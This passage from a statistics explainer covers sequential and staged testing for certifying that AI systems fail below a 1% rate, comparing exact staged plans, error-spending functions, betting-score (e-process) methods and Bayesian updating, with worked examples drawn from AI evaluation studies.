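| 1 failure in 473 (pass) | 0.999% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| 4 failures in 473 | 1.92% | 1.48% | 2.04% |
| 2 failures in 299 | 2.09% | 2.09% | 2.01% |

The two orderings agree on the passes, so the choice between them matters little to an evaluator who reports a bound only for systems that pass. They disagree about failed systems, for which the stage-wise ordering can give strange results. Suppose a system fails once in the first stage and then fails all 174 trials of the second. Its stage-wise bound is only 1.58%, lower than the bound for a system whose testing stopped after two failures in 299 trials. The procedure still has 95% confidence because a system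 that bad almost never reaches the second stage, but 1.58% would be a misleading description of that system.

Ordering by observed rate avoids this, and is probably the easier choice to explain for a failure rate. Other orderings can give tighter limits in particular designs. Lloyd proposes two exact methods that do better than Jennison and Turnbull's across ten designs, and proves a result that keeps the limits consistent with the test's decision. *Exact confidence limits for the probability of response in two-stage designs* (2018) argues against ranking by the total number of responses, because many different results then share the same limit. The evaluator has to choose the ordering before seeing the data, because picking the most favorable bound afterwards would bring back the error that the method removes.

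### Repairing the running example

The plan can reach 95% confidence with stricter pass marks. Suppose a system passes if it has no failures in 368 trials. If it has exactly one, it gets another 129 trials and passes if they are all clean. At the 1% limit, the false-pass probability is

$$0.99^{368} + 368 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{367} \times 0.99^{129} = 0.0248 + 0.0252 = 0.0499$$

(The unrounded terms sum to 0.04993.) The 95% upper bound is now 0.81% after a clean first stage and just under 1% after the second route, so passing by either route supports the claim.

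When the stages are fixed in advance and the confidence is calculated exactly, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the staged test 92% of the time, after an average of 401 trials. The single-stage test has the same chance of passing it, to the nearest percentage point, but takes 473 trials.

Exact calculation saves trials here compared with the Bonferroni correction, a common shortcut that divides the 5% equally and treats each stage as a separate test at 2.5%. Under either method, passing at the first stage takes 368 trials without a failure, but passing with one failure takes 555 trials in total with Bonferroni and 497 with exact calculation.

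The evaluator doesn't have to divide the error equally. The table shows other plans of the same form, each with the shortest second stage that keeps the total error within 5%. The averages assume that every stage runs to its end.

| Clean trials to pass at once | Further clean trials after one failure | Error used in stage 1 | Error used in stage 2 | Chance of a pass at a true rate of 0.1% | Average trials at that rate |
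|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 575 | 0.0495 | 0.0005 | 87% | 427 |
| 330 | 217 | 0.0363 | 0.0137 | 91% | 382 |
| 368 | 129 | 0.0248 | 0.0252 | 92% | 401 |
| 420 | 57 | 0.0147 | 0.0351 | 92% | 436 |

The first row shows the result of keeping the original 299-trial pass mark. That stage uses nearly all of the 5%, so a system with one failure then needs 575 more clean trials rather than 174. A slightly longer first stage makes the second one much shorter.

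### Error budgets

A protocol's error budget is the total false-pass probability it allows, and most work on staged clinical trials concerns how to divide it. Pocock's rule applies the same threshold at every look, which for five looks is the 0.0158 from his lymphoma example. O'Brien and Fleming proposed a rule in 1979 that makes early stopping very hard. With five looks, its thresholds are roughly 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0085, 0.023 and 0.041. The last is close to the ordinary 0.05, so a trial that runs to its planned end loses little from the earlier looks. Under Pocock's rule, a trial has a better chance of stopping early but faces a stricter test at the end.

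Both rules fix the number and spacing of the looks. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the list of thresholds with a spending function, which gives the share of the budget that the evaluator may have used by any point. Let $t$ be the fraction of the planned data collected so far and $\alpha$ the whole budget. Two standard choices imitate Pocock's rule and O'Brien and Fleming's:

$$\alpha_{\text{P}}(t) = \alpha \ln\bigl(1+(e-1)t\bigr), \qquad \alpha_{\text{OBF}}(t) = 2 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

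Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% budget. Halfway through, the Pocock version has released 3.1 of the 5 percentage points, and the O'Brien-Fleming version only 0.56. At each look, the evaluator sets the pass mark so that the error used so far stays within the amount released. NCSS's *Group-Sequential Analysis for One Proportion*, a manual for a commercial statistics program, describes a procedure that offers both functions for a single proportion and recalculates the boundaries at each stage from the data collected.

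These rules come from trials in which treatments can look very good early on. In a test for rare failures, the best possible early result is zero failures. Using only 0.56% of error at a 1% limit takes 517 trials without a failure, more than the whole single-stage test with one failure allowed. An O'Brien-Fleming plan of ordinary length therefore could not pass a system at the halfway look. For low failure rates, it makes more sense to choose the split by comparing exact plans, as in the table above, than to use a default from medical trials.

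### Two AI applications from 2026

In the hospital protocol for an AI diagnostic agent, Qiu and colleagues check the single-run version at a nominal error of 5%. If it fails, they check the five-run version on the same calibration cases, again at 5%. They acknowledge that the overall error could be as high as 10%, twice the nominal level.

They also calculate how many more accepted cases a correction would require. At the nominal level, a version with no errors qualifies after 52 accepted cases. If each check is allowed half the total error rate, it needs 73. The figure of 52 is also too low by an exact calculation, because it comes from the approximate Wilson interval. A version that is right in exactly 95% of accepted cases gets 52 in a row right 6.9% of the time, so an exact test at 5% would require 59.

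The main experiments used about 150 accepted cases, and the approximation is better at that size. The Wilson rule then allows three errors, and a version exactly at the target passes 5.5% of the time. Halving the error probability allowed at each check would reduce the limit to two errors and the chance of passing to 1.8%.

The study's observed results are below the 10% ceiling but hardly test it, because the ceiling concerns versions at the target. Over 200 random splits of the data in each setting, the share in which the protocol certified a version that then missed the target on the held-out cases ranged from 0% to 3.5%. The highest share came from patients with acute abdominal pain, where the protocol moved on to the five-run version in 165 splits and certified it in 164 of them. That version was right in 99% of the cases it accepted, well above the 95% target. The splits are also not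 independent, because they reuse the same patients.

The recursion can't give the exact overall error here, because both checks use the same cases and the error depends on how often the two versions make mistakes on the same patients. Without a model of that, the evaluator must either add the two errors or use fresh cases for the second check. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability*, do both for software that identifies the state of a physical system. The software first tests the expected state with part of the error budget. If that fails, it uses the rest of the budget to test a wider set of candidates on new measurements.

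The other application concerns a system that loses its certification and has to earn it again many times. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated 24 such re-certifications, each with 400 trials and a limit rate of 5%, and repeated the whole series 5,000 times. In each round, the version under test had a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise its rate was exactly at the limit. The study compares three ways of spending a 5% budget:

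- Halving allows 2.5% error in the first round, 1.25% in the next, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%.
- A fixed reset allows 5% every time, which deVadoss describes as common practice.
- Alpha-investing treats the budget as an account. Each test costs something and each certification earns some back, so a system that keeps passing can keep being tested.

| Schedule | Series with at least one false certification | Acceptable versions certified |
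|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 21% |
| Fixed reset | 23.1% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 92% |

Halving protects well, but after about the fifteenth round it certifies hardly any acceptable versions. The pass mark approaches zero failures, and a version with a 2% failure rate has only a 0.03% chance of completing 400 trials without a failure.

Alpha-investing did worse than the fixed reset on both measures, but its guarantee is meant to limit, roughly, the share of certifications that are false, rather than to prevent every false one. That share was 2.7%, within the 5% allowed. The fixed reset's share was 1.6%, but only because most versions were acceptable. If all 24 versions had been at the limit, the same measure would have been about 47% for the fixed reset.

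The simulation does not include a plan with a fixed maximum number of rounds. An evaluator who knows that there will be at most 24 rounds can give each one an equal share of the budget, about 0.2%. The pass mark is then 8 failures in 400. In the same scenario, 59% of acceptable versions would qualify, nearly three times as many as with halving, which has to leave some of the budget for an unlimited number of later rounds. A false certification would occur in 1.2% of series.

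All the data are synthetic, and deVadoss added the scenario with versions at the limit after the first run. In the original scenario, unacceptable versions failed 8% of the time, and no schedule passed more than a tiny fraction of them. The fixed-reset result is easy to confirm, though. With 400 trials, the exact test passes a version at the limit 3.55% of the time, so 22.7% of series would contain at least one false certification.

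### When evaluators depart from the plan

The obvious objection to fixing the stages in advance is that real evaluations often don't follow their plans. A deadline moves, a batch of trials finishes late, or a reviewer asks for results a week early. The exact calculation assumes the planned stages, so it is of little use when the evaluation departs from them.

Spending functions handle many of these cases because the evaluator doesn't have to fix the number or timing of looks in advance. The repaired plan uses about half of its allowed false-pass probability at 368 trials. The evaluator could then hold the second look at 497 trials, allowing one failure in total, or at 675 trials, allowing two. Either choice keeps the overall false-pass probability just under 5%. If computing time runs short, the evaluator can switch from 675 trials to 497 and allow one failure instead of two.

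The timing of later looks must not depend on the results so far. Suppose the evaluator checks at 497 trials, finds two failures, and then decides to take the second look at 675. This gives an at-limit system another way to pass and raises the false-pass probability to 6.3%. The paperwork would look the same as if the schedule had been fixed in advance, since both would show two looks and a budget of 5%.

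Repeated confidence intervals let the evaluator report an interval at every planned look and stop there for reasons unrelated to the pass mark, such as cost. Robertson and colleagues explain that each interval comes from inverting the staged test at that look, using that look's own threshold. These intervals are wider than those from a method tied to one stopping rule.

Evaluators can even change the plan in response to the results, as long as the change doesn't raise an at-limit system's chance of passing from that point. Statisticians call this the conditional error principle. After one failure in the first 368 trials, for example, an at-limit system still has a 27.3% chance of passing the remaining 129. The evaluator may replace those 129 trials with any other test that such a system passes at most 27.3% of the time, such as 257 trials with one more failure allowed. The overall false-pass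 probability stays below 5%.

This requires an original plan, because the remaining chance is calculated from it. Testing without a recorded plan is a harder problem. This also requires the system to be the same before and after the change, so it doesn't work if the developer retrains the model between stages.

The principle is least helpful after a second failure, which is when evaluators most want to use it. The system can no longer pass the original plan, so the only replacement test that stays within the false-pass budget is one that no at-limit system can pass. The evaluator can still start again with a new test, but that test's false-pass probability adds to what the first test has already used.

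## The case for evidence that stays valid whenever testing stops

An exact plan protects an evaluator who keeps to it, but people who run tests often look at a batch of results, talk it over, and decide whether to go on. The statistician George Barnard made this point in his 1947 review of Wald's book on sequential analysis. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) return to it in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, where they see writing a stopping rule in advance as pretending that all the later decisions came from a single strategy.

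Another approach is to change the measure of evidence. If a system at the limit rate is unlikely ever to produce strong evidence of safety, even in a test that never ends, then the evidence stays valid whenever the evaluator stops and for whatever reason. The evaluator doesn't need to plan stages.

### A betting score for the 1% limit

An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the system fails at least 1% of the time, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 1%. The gambler stakes all the money on every trial, and the amount held at any point is the betting score, which statisticians call an e-process. A large gain is unlikely at fair odds, so a high score is evidence against the claim.

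The gambler also needs a view of how often the system really fails. Suppose it is 0.2%. A trial without a failure has probability 0.998 on that view and 0.99 at the limit, so it multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.0081. A failure multiplies the score by 0.002/0.01, which is 0.2. After $n$ trials with $x$ failures, the score is

$$S_n = \left(\frac{0.998}{0.99}\right)^{n-x} \times 0.2^{\,x}$$

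The system passes once the score reaches 20, which takes 373 trials if there are no failures. Each failure removes four-fifths of the score, and making up the loss takes about 200 more failure-free trials. The system therefore passes at trial 574 with one failure and at trial 775 with two. The corresponding single-stage tests take 299, 473 and 628 trials, so being able to stop at any time requires a fifth to a quarter more trials.

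The 299-trial test is a betting score with everything staked on a failure rate of zero. Each clean trial multiplies the score by 1/0.99, the most that fair odds allow, and the score first passes 20 at trial 299. A failure multiplies the score by zero, and no number of later clean trials can raise it again. An evaluator who extends the test after a failure is in effect betting with new money without counting the money already lost.

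### Why a bad system seldom reaches 20

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. For the running example, the proof of Ville's inequality takes five steps.

1. If the system fails with probability $p$, the average multiplier on the next trial is $(1-p)\times 0.998/0.99 + p \times 0.2$. At $p = 0.01$ this is $0.998 + 0.002 = 1$. At higher values of $p$ it is below 1, because failures become more common and each one shrinks the score.
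2. The gambler chose the bet before the trial. So whatever has happened so far, the expected score after the next trial is no higher than the current score.
3. Now freeze the score at the moment it first reaches 20. From then on its multiplier is exactly 1, so the frozen score still can't rise on average. It started at 1, and its expected value after any number of trials is therefore at most 1.
4. The score is never negative. If it has reached 20 by trial $n$ with probability $P$, those cases alone contribute at least $20P$ to the expected value. So $20P \le 1$, and $P$ is at most 1/20.
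5. This holds for every $n$. The probability of ever reaching 20, in a test of any length, is therefore also at most 1/20.

The false-pass probability is thus at most 5% for every stopping rule, including rules nobody wrote down. An evaluator may also give up on a system at any point, because that only removes chances to pass. In practice evaluators need a cutoff, because an at-limit system that never reaches 20 would otherwise stay in testing forever.

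*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Lv and colleagues, 2026) splits the initial unit of money into four parts, which show why a method might use less than its full 5%. For a system at exactly 1% in an endless test, only two of these parts matter. If the system never passes, its score shrinks toward zero. If it passes, it does so on a clean trial, with a score between 20 and 20.16. Its chance of ever passing is therefore between 4.96% and 5%, so the method uses almost all of the 5%.

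The proof assumes that, if the claim under test is true, each new trial has at least a 1% chance of failure given all the earlier results. The failure rate can vary from trial to trial. The evaluator can therefore choose the next test case based on the last result, as long as the claim covers every case the evaluator might choose. Prompts from the same template can still violate the assumption, because a clean answer to one makes a failure on the next less likely.

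### A figure for any record, at any time

A score below 20 also gives a confidence level. One failure in 473 trials gives a score of about 8.9. By the same proof, a system at the 1% limit has at most an 11.2% chance of ever scoring that high. The confidence that the failure rate is below 1% is therefore 88.8%, whatever the stopping rule, provided that the evaluator chose the 0.2% bet beforehand. The same record gives 95.0% confidence in a single-stage test and 92.4% under the extension plan.

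The order of the results can raise this figure a little. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that one divided by the highest score so far works like a P value, whether the evaluator stops now or continues. If the failure came on trial 299, the score had reached 11.0 just before it, which gives 90.9%. If the failure came before trial 274, the final score is the highest, and the figure is 88.8%.

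An evaluator can use the same idea to get an upper bound on the failure rate. They keep a separate score against each candidate rate and discard a rate once its score reaches 20. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being discarded, so there is at least a 95% chance that the bounds at every look are all correct. Statisticians call such a series of bounds a confidence sequence. With the 0.2% bet, the bound is 1.19% after 299 clean trials and 1.21% after one failure in 473. The second figure is close to the 1.13% that an exact calculation gives when the reader knows the evaluator followed the extension plan.

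Some confidence sequences are far too wide for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers to a prompt until a bound on the share of unacceptable answers clears a limit or rules it out. After $n$ answers, the bound lies above the observed rate by

$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log\bigl(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\bigr)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed error. With $\delta$ at 5% and no bad answers at all, this falls to 1% only after about 32,300 answers, against 373 trials for the betting score. The formula allows for as much random variation as a 50% failure rate would produce, and a system that rarely fails varies much less.

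As printed, the formula is also slightly too narrow to do what it promises. Over successive doublings of the sample it allows error in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and that series has no finite sum. For a prompt with a true rate of exactly 50%, the bound is certain to fail at some point. (Rates near 1% are safe, since the bound is so wide there.)

### From Wald's test to e-processes

The score is the ratio of the probability of the results at a 0.2% failure rate to their probability at 1%. Wald built his wartime sequential probability ratio test on this ratio, before the score had its current name. If $\alpha$ is the allowed chance of passing a system with a 1% failure rate, and $\beta$ is the allowed chance of failing one with a 0.2% rate, the system passes when the ratio reaches an upper boundary of $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and fails when it drops to a lower boundary of $\beta/(1-\alpha)$.

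With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 10%, the boundaries are 18 and about 0.105. A single failure can't end the test, but a second failure within the first 122 trials does. Wald's boundaries are approximations, and a pass mark of 18 guarantees only that the false-pass probability is at most 5.6%. An evaluator who needs a strict 5% limit should use 20.

*AgentAssay*, which adapts Wald's test to AI agents, notes that no other test with error probabilities as low takes fewer trials on average at either of the two pass rates being compared. Its version would need changes before it could support a safety claim, because it starts by assuming that the agent meets its required pass rate. In an example with a required rate of 90%, the 5% error probability is for failing an agent that meets that rate. An agent that has fallen to 80% may still pass the test about 10% of the time.

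Herbert Robbins and his colleagues turned these ideas into bounds. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) traces confidence sequences to a 1967 paper by Donald Darling and Robbins. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the subject then remained a niche until about 2017, when several general methods appeared for testing a whole set of possibilities at once. In 2021, Steven Howard, Ramdas and others published confidence sequences that assume little about the form of the data. Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen worked out how to choose the bet whose score grows fastest on average when the claim under test covers a large set of possibilities.

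In the running example, that set contains every failure rate of 1% or more. This case is easy because the 1% limit is the hardest of these rates to rule out, and a bet that is fair at 1% loses on average at every higher rate.

### Choosing the bet

The proof works for any bet below the limit, not just 0.2%. Two evaluators who choose different bets will report different confidence for the same record, but their guarantees are equally valid, and the choice affects only how soon good systems pass.

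| Bet on a failure rate of | Trials to pass with no failure | With one failure | With two failures | Highest true rate at which the score tends to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | never | never | 0% |
| 0.1% | 332 | 587 | 842 | 0.39% |
| 0.2% | 373 | 574 | 775 | 0.50% |
| 0.5% | 595 | 734 | 872 | 0.72% |
| Half the money on 0%, half on 0.2% | 326 | 660 | 861 | 0.50% |

The score grows fastest in the long run if the bet matches the true failure rate. A developer who saw about two failures per thousand in earlier, separate tests therefore has good reason to bet on 0.2%.

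A poor bet can greatly reduce a test's power, and *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a valid e-process may have none. With the 0.2% bet, the e-process for a system whose true rate is 0.7% has only about a 26% chance of ever reaching 20, even though that rate is below the limit and testing can continue forever.

An evaluator with no clear expectation can divide the money among several bets, as in the last row of the table. The total is still a betting score, because each part is. This division needs 47 fewer trials when there are no failures and 86 more when there is one. Ramdas and colleagues stress that the shares only describe how the gambler invests and need not represent anyone's beliefs about the system.

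The evaluator must set each bet before seeing the result on which it will be scored. Step 2 of the proof depends on this. Suppose an evaluator waits for the first 299 results, then claims to have bet on 0% if they are all clean and on 0.2% if they aren't. Either score would be valid on its own, but choosing between them after seeing the results lets an at-limit system pass with probability 7.2%, because it can pass under either bet. If the evaluator could pick the highest-scoring bet after every trial, an at-limit system would be certain to pass eventually.

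The gambler can, however, change the bet between trials, using the first hundred results to decide how to bet on the next one. A dated, written record of the bets is therefore the only part of a plan that this method requires.

If a developer retrains the model after a failure and the evaluator keeps multiplying the same score, a score of 20 is evidence against the claim that every version so far was at or above the limit, but most of that score may come from tests of the old version. To certify the new version, the evaluator has to restart the score at 1, which carries the same risk as any other retest.

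### The price in trials

The method needs more trials for any given number of failures, which is the other common objection to it. The average number of trials can still be reasonable, because good systems usually pass at the first opportunity. With the 0.2% bet, a system that fails 0.1% of the time passes at trial 373 in 69% of tests, by trial 574 in 90%, and by trial 775 in 97%. If the evaluator keeps testing, the system always passes eventually, after an average of about 467 trials, which is close to the 473 trials of the fixed-length test.

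When the trial budget is fixed, a well-designed staged plan needs fewer trials than the betting score. The repaired plan, with stages of 368 and 129 trials, uses 401 trials on average for this system and passes it 92% of the time. If an evaluator uses the betting score but always stops by trial 574, a system exactly at the limit has only a 3.5% chance of passing, which leaves 1.5 percentage points of the permitted error unused.

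De la Peña and colleagues show how to recover that loss. An evaluator who commits to a maximum number of trials can lower the pass mark until the probability of a false pass within those trials is 5%. For a maximum of 574 trials, an exact calculation lowers the mark from 20 to 14.8. A system then passes after 335 clean trials, or after 536 trials with one failure. The claim of 95% confidence remains valid if the evaluator stops early, but not if testing continues past trial 574.

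A random draw can also increase the test's power. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) adds one at the final stop if the score has not reached its threshold. In the running example, a system that stops with a score of 8.9 would pass with probability 8.9/20, or about 45%. The average false-pass probability stays within 5%, but a regulator seems very unlikely to accept a safety claim that depends on a random draw.

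Experiments with AI systems give a sense of the trade-off in other settings. *CITE* (2026) concerns self-consistency, in which a language model answers the same question many times and the most frequent answer is chosen. The method certifies that an answer is the model's most likely one, and lets the user stop sampling at any time. It certified answers less often than a strong method that fixes the sample size in advance, by up to 8.7 percentage points. A simpler fixed-size method did far worse than CITE. On one set of questions, it certified an answer in only 11% of cases, while CITE did so in at least 98%, with an average of about 12 samples.

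### Audits that follow the trail

Auditors of AI systems often pick their test cases as they go, looking where the last failure suggested. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, practitioners commonly assemble just 10 to 50 cases this way. Such a sample says little about the system's average performance, because the auditor went looking for trouble. The paper therefore tests two other claims:

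- The model's claim is that the system performs acceptably in every sufficiently large subgroup of cases. In the experiments, that means every subgroup making up at least 5% of the total.
- The auditor's claim is that their way of searching will end up in a subgroup where the system performs badly.

The model's claim and the auditor's claim each have a betting score against them. Failures raise the score against the model's claim, and if that score reaches 20, the auditor has shown that the system has a weak spot. Correct answers raise the score against the auditor's claim, and if that score reaches 20, the system has passed this audit.

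The two claims can't both be true, so the auditor can use the full 5% for each. But the second score can start only after the auditor has tested a number of cases set in advance. Until then, the auditor might still find the weak spot, and the paper proves that any valid test at that stage would be no more likely to pass a good system than a bad one.

In the first experiment, the researchers used science questions from the GPQA benchmark to simulate systems that were worse at chemistry, particularly at higher levels. They ran each method 100 times. An automated auditor that learned from each annotated answer found the weakness more often than auditors with a fixed sampling scheme. The best-performing score adjusted its bets as results came in and kept some money in reserve in case the auditor took a while to find the right area. An auditor that already knew where to look needed only 15 to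 25 cases.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The audit threshold was 83%. The automated auditor gradually moved towards the weak categories without being told which they were.

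These small numbers are plausible. In a category where the system is right 58% of the time, a gambler who bets on exactly that figure multiplies the score by about 1.19 per case on average and reaches 20 after roughly 17 cases. So few cases are enough to expose the weakness because it is large. Certifying a very good system takes far more cases, because showing that a failure rate is below 1% requires at least 299 trials with any bet.

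A pass also depends on how good the auditor is at finding weak spots. The auditors with fixed sampling schemes often passed systems that had a weak spot because they were poor at finding it. The paper calls these passes mathematically correct but warns against taking them as evidence that the system is robust. When a system had no weak spot, the better auditors needed more cases to declare a pass.

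### Benchmarks with fewer labels

Marking a language model's answers costs money, especially when people do it, so several methods try to estimate a model's score from part of a benchmark. *CELEUS* (2026) selects questions one at a time from a fixed pool and stops when its confidence interval is five percentage points wide. A smaller language model makes a rough guess for each unmarked question, and the method more often selects questions where that guess is likely to be wrong. A correction for each question's chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased, and betting scores keep the interval valid every time it is checked.

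Simulation results support the validity claim. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, groups the questions using the same answers it then analyses. In a synthetic test, its nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time at the stopping point. The methods based on betting scores missed it 2.1% to 3.0% of the time.

The savings need more care. CELEUS used 54% to 62% fewer labels than a plain betting method that picks questions at random:

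| Benchmark | Plain betting method | CELEUS without the smaller model | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

An evaluator who fixed the sample size in advance would need at most about 1,540 labels for an ordinary 95% interval of the same width, by the usual normal formula. So CELEUS greatly reduces the number of labels needed for continuous monitoring, but on these benchmarks it still needs at least twice as many as a test with one planned look. An interval five points wide is also too wide to be useful for a 1% limit.

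Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the records of earlier models to predict which questions will be most informative about a new one. But in simulations with 500 questions, no selection rule was best throughout, and choosing questions at random was often competitive. They attribute this partly to the betting. If a rule rarely picks a question, its answer must count heavily when it does come up, so the gambler has to keep every bet small to avoid ruin. The work is preliminary, and all the test data are synthetic.

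Hait considers evaluators who want a separate bound for each category of task, with all the bounds valid together whenever they check the results. They can combine these bounds into an interval for the overall average, but in a simplified case with $J$ equal categories, that interval is at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as wide as one from pooled data. With ten categories, reaching a decision on the overall average takes roughly ten times as many trials. An evaluator who needs only the overall average should therefore pool the data.

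### Comparing robots

Robot trials are slow, and researchers often judge a new control policy on 10 to 60 of them. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use a betting score to decide whether a new policy beats an old one. Each round runs both policies and gives each a mark between 0 and 1. The score is then multiplied by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

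where $r$ is the mark and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money at stake. The method adjusts $\xi$ from earlier rounds only. If the new policy is no better, the average multiplier is at most 1, and the proof for the 1% limit carries over unchanged.

The betting method was tested by replaying existing data from five simulated tasks, with 200 runs of each policy per task, or 2,000 in total. When the scores recorded only success or failure, the method stopped after 1,488 runs. When they gave partial credit for completed subtasks, it stopped after 598, which is 70% fewer than the full 2,000. On physical robots, with partial credit, it stopped after 286 of 500 runs.

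The percentages depend on the original size of the experiments, which Snyder and colleagues describe as arbitrary for the physical robots. A fixed test half as long would have made the saving look much smaller. Partial credit also accounts for more of the simulated saving than early stopping does. Of the 598 runs, 400 were on a single task where the method never reached a decision.

Their simulations with success-or-failure marks distinguish the extra rounds needed for flexibility in when to stop from those caused by a poor bet. STEP, a sequential test designed for such marks that uses up nearly all of its permitted error, took an average of 95 rounds. The new betting method took 118, and an older, general-purpose betting method took 225. On the hardest comparisons, the new method detected the better policy 97% of the time, against 59% for the older one. Both betting methods are valid at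 any stopping time, and the difference in rounds between them is several times larger than the difference between the new one and STEP.

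## The case for Bayesian updating, where the stopping rule drops out

An exact plan and a betting score both cap how often a system that fails at the limit rate can pass. Bayesian statistics instead gives the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the limit. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it on the results using Bayes' theorem to get the posterior probability. The stopping rule doesn't enter the calculation, so an evaluator can extend a test after a failure and keep using the same formula.

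### The likelihood principle

Take the record of one failure in 473 trials. If the evaluator fixed 473 trials in advance, a system with failure rate $p$ produces this record with probability $473\,p(1-p)^{472}$, because the failure can fall on any trial. Under the extension plan the failure has to come in the first 299 trials, so the probability is $299\,p(1-p)^{472}$. The two expressions differ only in a constant. With a prior $\pi(p)$ and the constant written as $c$, Bayes' theorem gives

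$$\pi(p \mid \text{data}) = \frac{c\,p(1-p)^{472}\,\pi(p)}{\int_0^1 c\,q(1-q)^{472}\,\pi(q)\,dq}$$

and $c$ cancels. Statisticians call the part that depends on $p$ the likelihood. According to the likelihood principle, it contains all the evidence that the data provide about the failure rate.

Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle in 1962 from two premises that many statisticians accept. The first is that a summary that loses no information about the rate is as good as the full data. The second is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that was run matters. James Berger and Robert Wolpert defended the principle in their book *The Likelihood Principle* (1988), but critics still dispute Birnbaum's derivation.

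The strict and lenient evaluators each observe 299 trials without a failure, though they would have reacted differently to one. The system behaved identically in both tests, so a plan that never took effect seems like no reason to trust the system less.

Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage made this case to psychologists in 1963. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a blog post that opposes their view, quotes their claim that data mean the same thing even if the researcher stops only when they meet a criterion they were sure to meet eventually. *Lucien Le Cam* (2013), from the same blog, quotes them on a practical advantage of this view, that experimenters may keep collecting data until they have proved their point, disproved it, or run out of "time, money or patience".

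### The same probability for both records

A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After $x$ failures in $n$ trials, the posterior is then a beta distribution with parameters $x+1$ and $n-x+1$, and the probability that the rate is 1% or more is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n+1}{i}\, 0.01^i\, 0.99^{\,n+1-i}$$

With no failures in 299 trials, the posterior probability that the system is above the limit is $0.99^{300} = 0.0490$. With one failure in 473 trials, it is $0.99^{474} + 474 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{473} = 0.0494$. The posterior probability that the system is below the limit is therefore 95.1% in both cases, whether or not the evaluator planned the extension.

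The sum is the single-stage formula with one extra trial. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, prove that with a uniform prior the required number of trials is always one less than the classical number. Here that means 298 instead of 299, and 472 instead of 473. The two approaches therefore require almost the same number of trials for a single-stage test, but once the evaluator extends the test, the classical confidence drops to 92.4% while the posterior does not change.

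### What holds on average over the prior

If a million systems whose true failure rates follow the uniform prior were tested under the extension plan, about 3,333 would complete 299 clean trials and pass. Another 1,334 would fail exactly once in the first stage, complete the next 174 trials without a failure, and also pass. About 229 of these 4,667 systems, or 4.9%, would have a true failure rate above 1%, which matches the posterior probability.

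The same holds for any stopping rule. Among all the systems that would produce a particular trial-by-trial record, the posterior is the share that are below the limit. Whether testing stops at that record depends only on the record, so the stopping rule affects the safe and unsafe systems in this group equally. If at most 5% of the systems in the group for each passing record are unsafe, then at most 5% of all passing systems are unsafe.

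The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated this in 2014 by simulating 20,000 experiments under each of two hypotheses. He stopped each experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The odds he calculated matched how often each hypothesis had produced the data. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) describe and repeat his simulations in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, and Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) prove a general version of the result in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*.

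The evaluator can ignore the stopping rule but must include every result. Suppose a developer runs the 299-trial test three times on an unchanged system. The first attempt ends with a failure on trial 60, the second ends with a failure on trial 90, and the third has no failures. The third attempt alone gives 95.1%, but the full record of two failures in 449 trials gives 83%. The decision to stop must also depend only on the recorded results. A developer who stops because of private tests is using information that the posterior leaves out.

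### One fixed failure rate

The 5% is an average over systems, not a guarantee for a system with a particular failure rate. Suppose an evaluator updates the posterior after every trial and passes the system as soon as the posterior probability reaches 95%. With a uniform prior, each chance to pass comes just one trial earlier than for an evaluator who watches the classical upper bound. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time is therefore again certain to pass if testing can continue indefinitely.

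This is consistent with the 5% average because the uniform prior contains few such systems. It puts only 1% of all systems between a 1% and a 2% failure rate, and half above 50%, where almost any test catches them. Real submissions probably look different. If half of all systems fail 0.8% of the time and half fail 1.2%, then 21% of the systems that pass the extension plan are above the limit. This is more than 5% because the uniform prior is wrong for this population. The extension isn't the cause, since the 299-trial test alone would give 23%.

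Peter Armitage, who later calculated the error rates for repeated looks at the data, objected to Savage in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He agreed that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against them. He thought that if an investigator deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, readers who don't know this will be misled.

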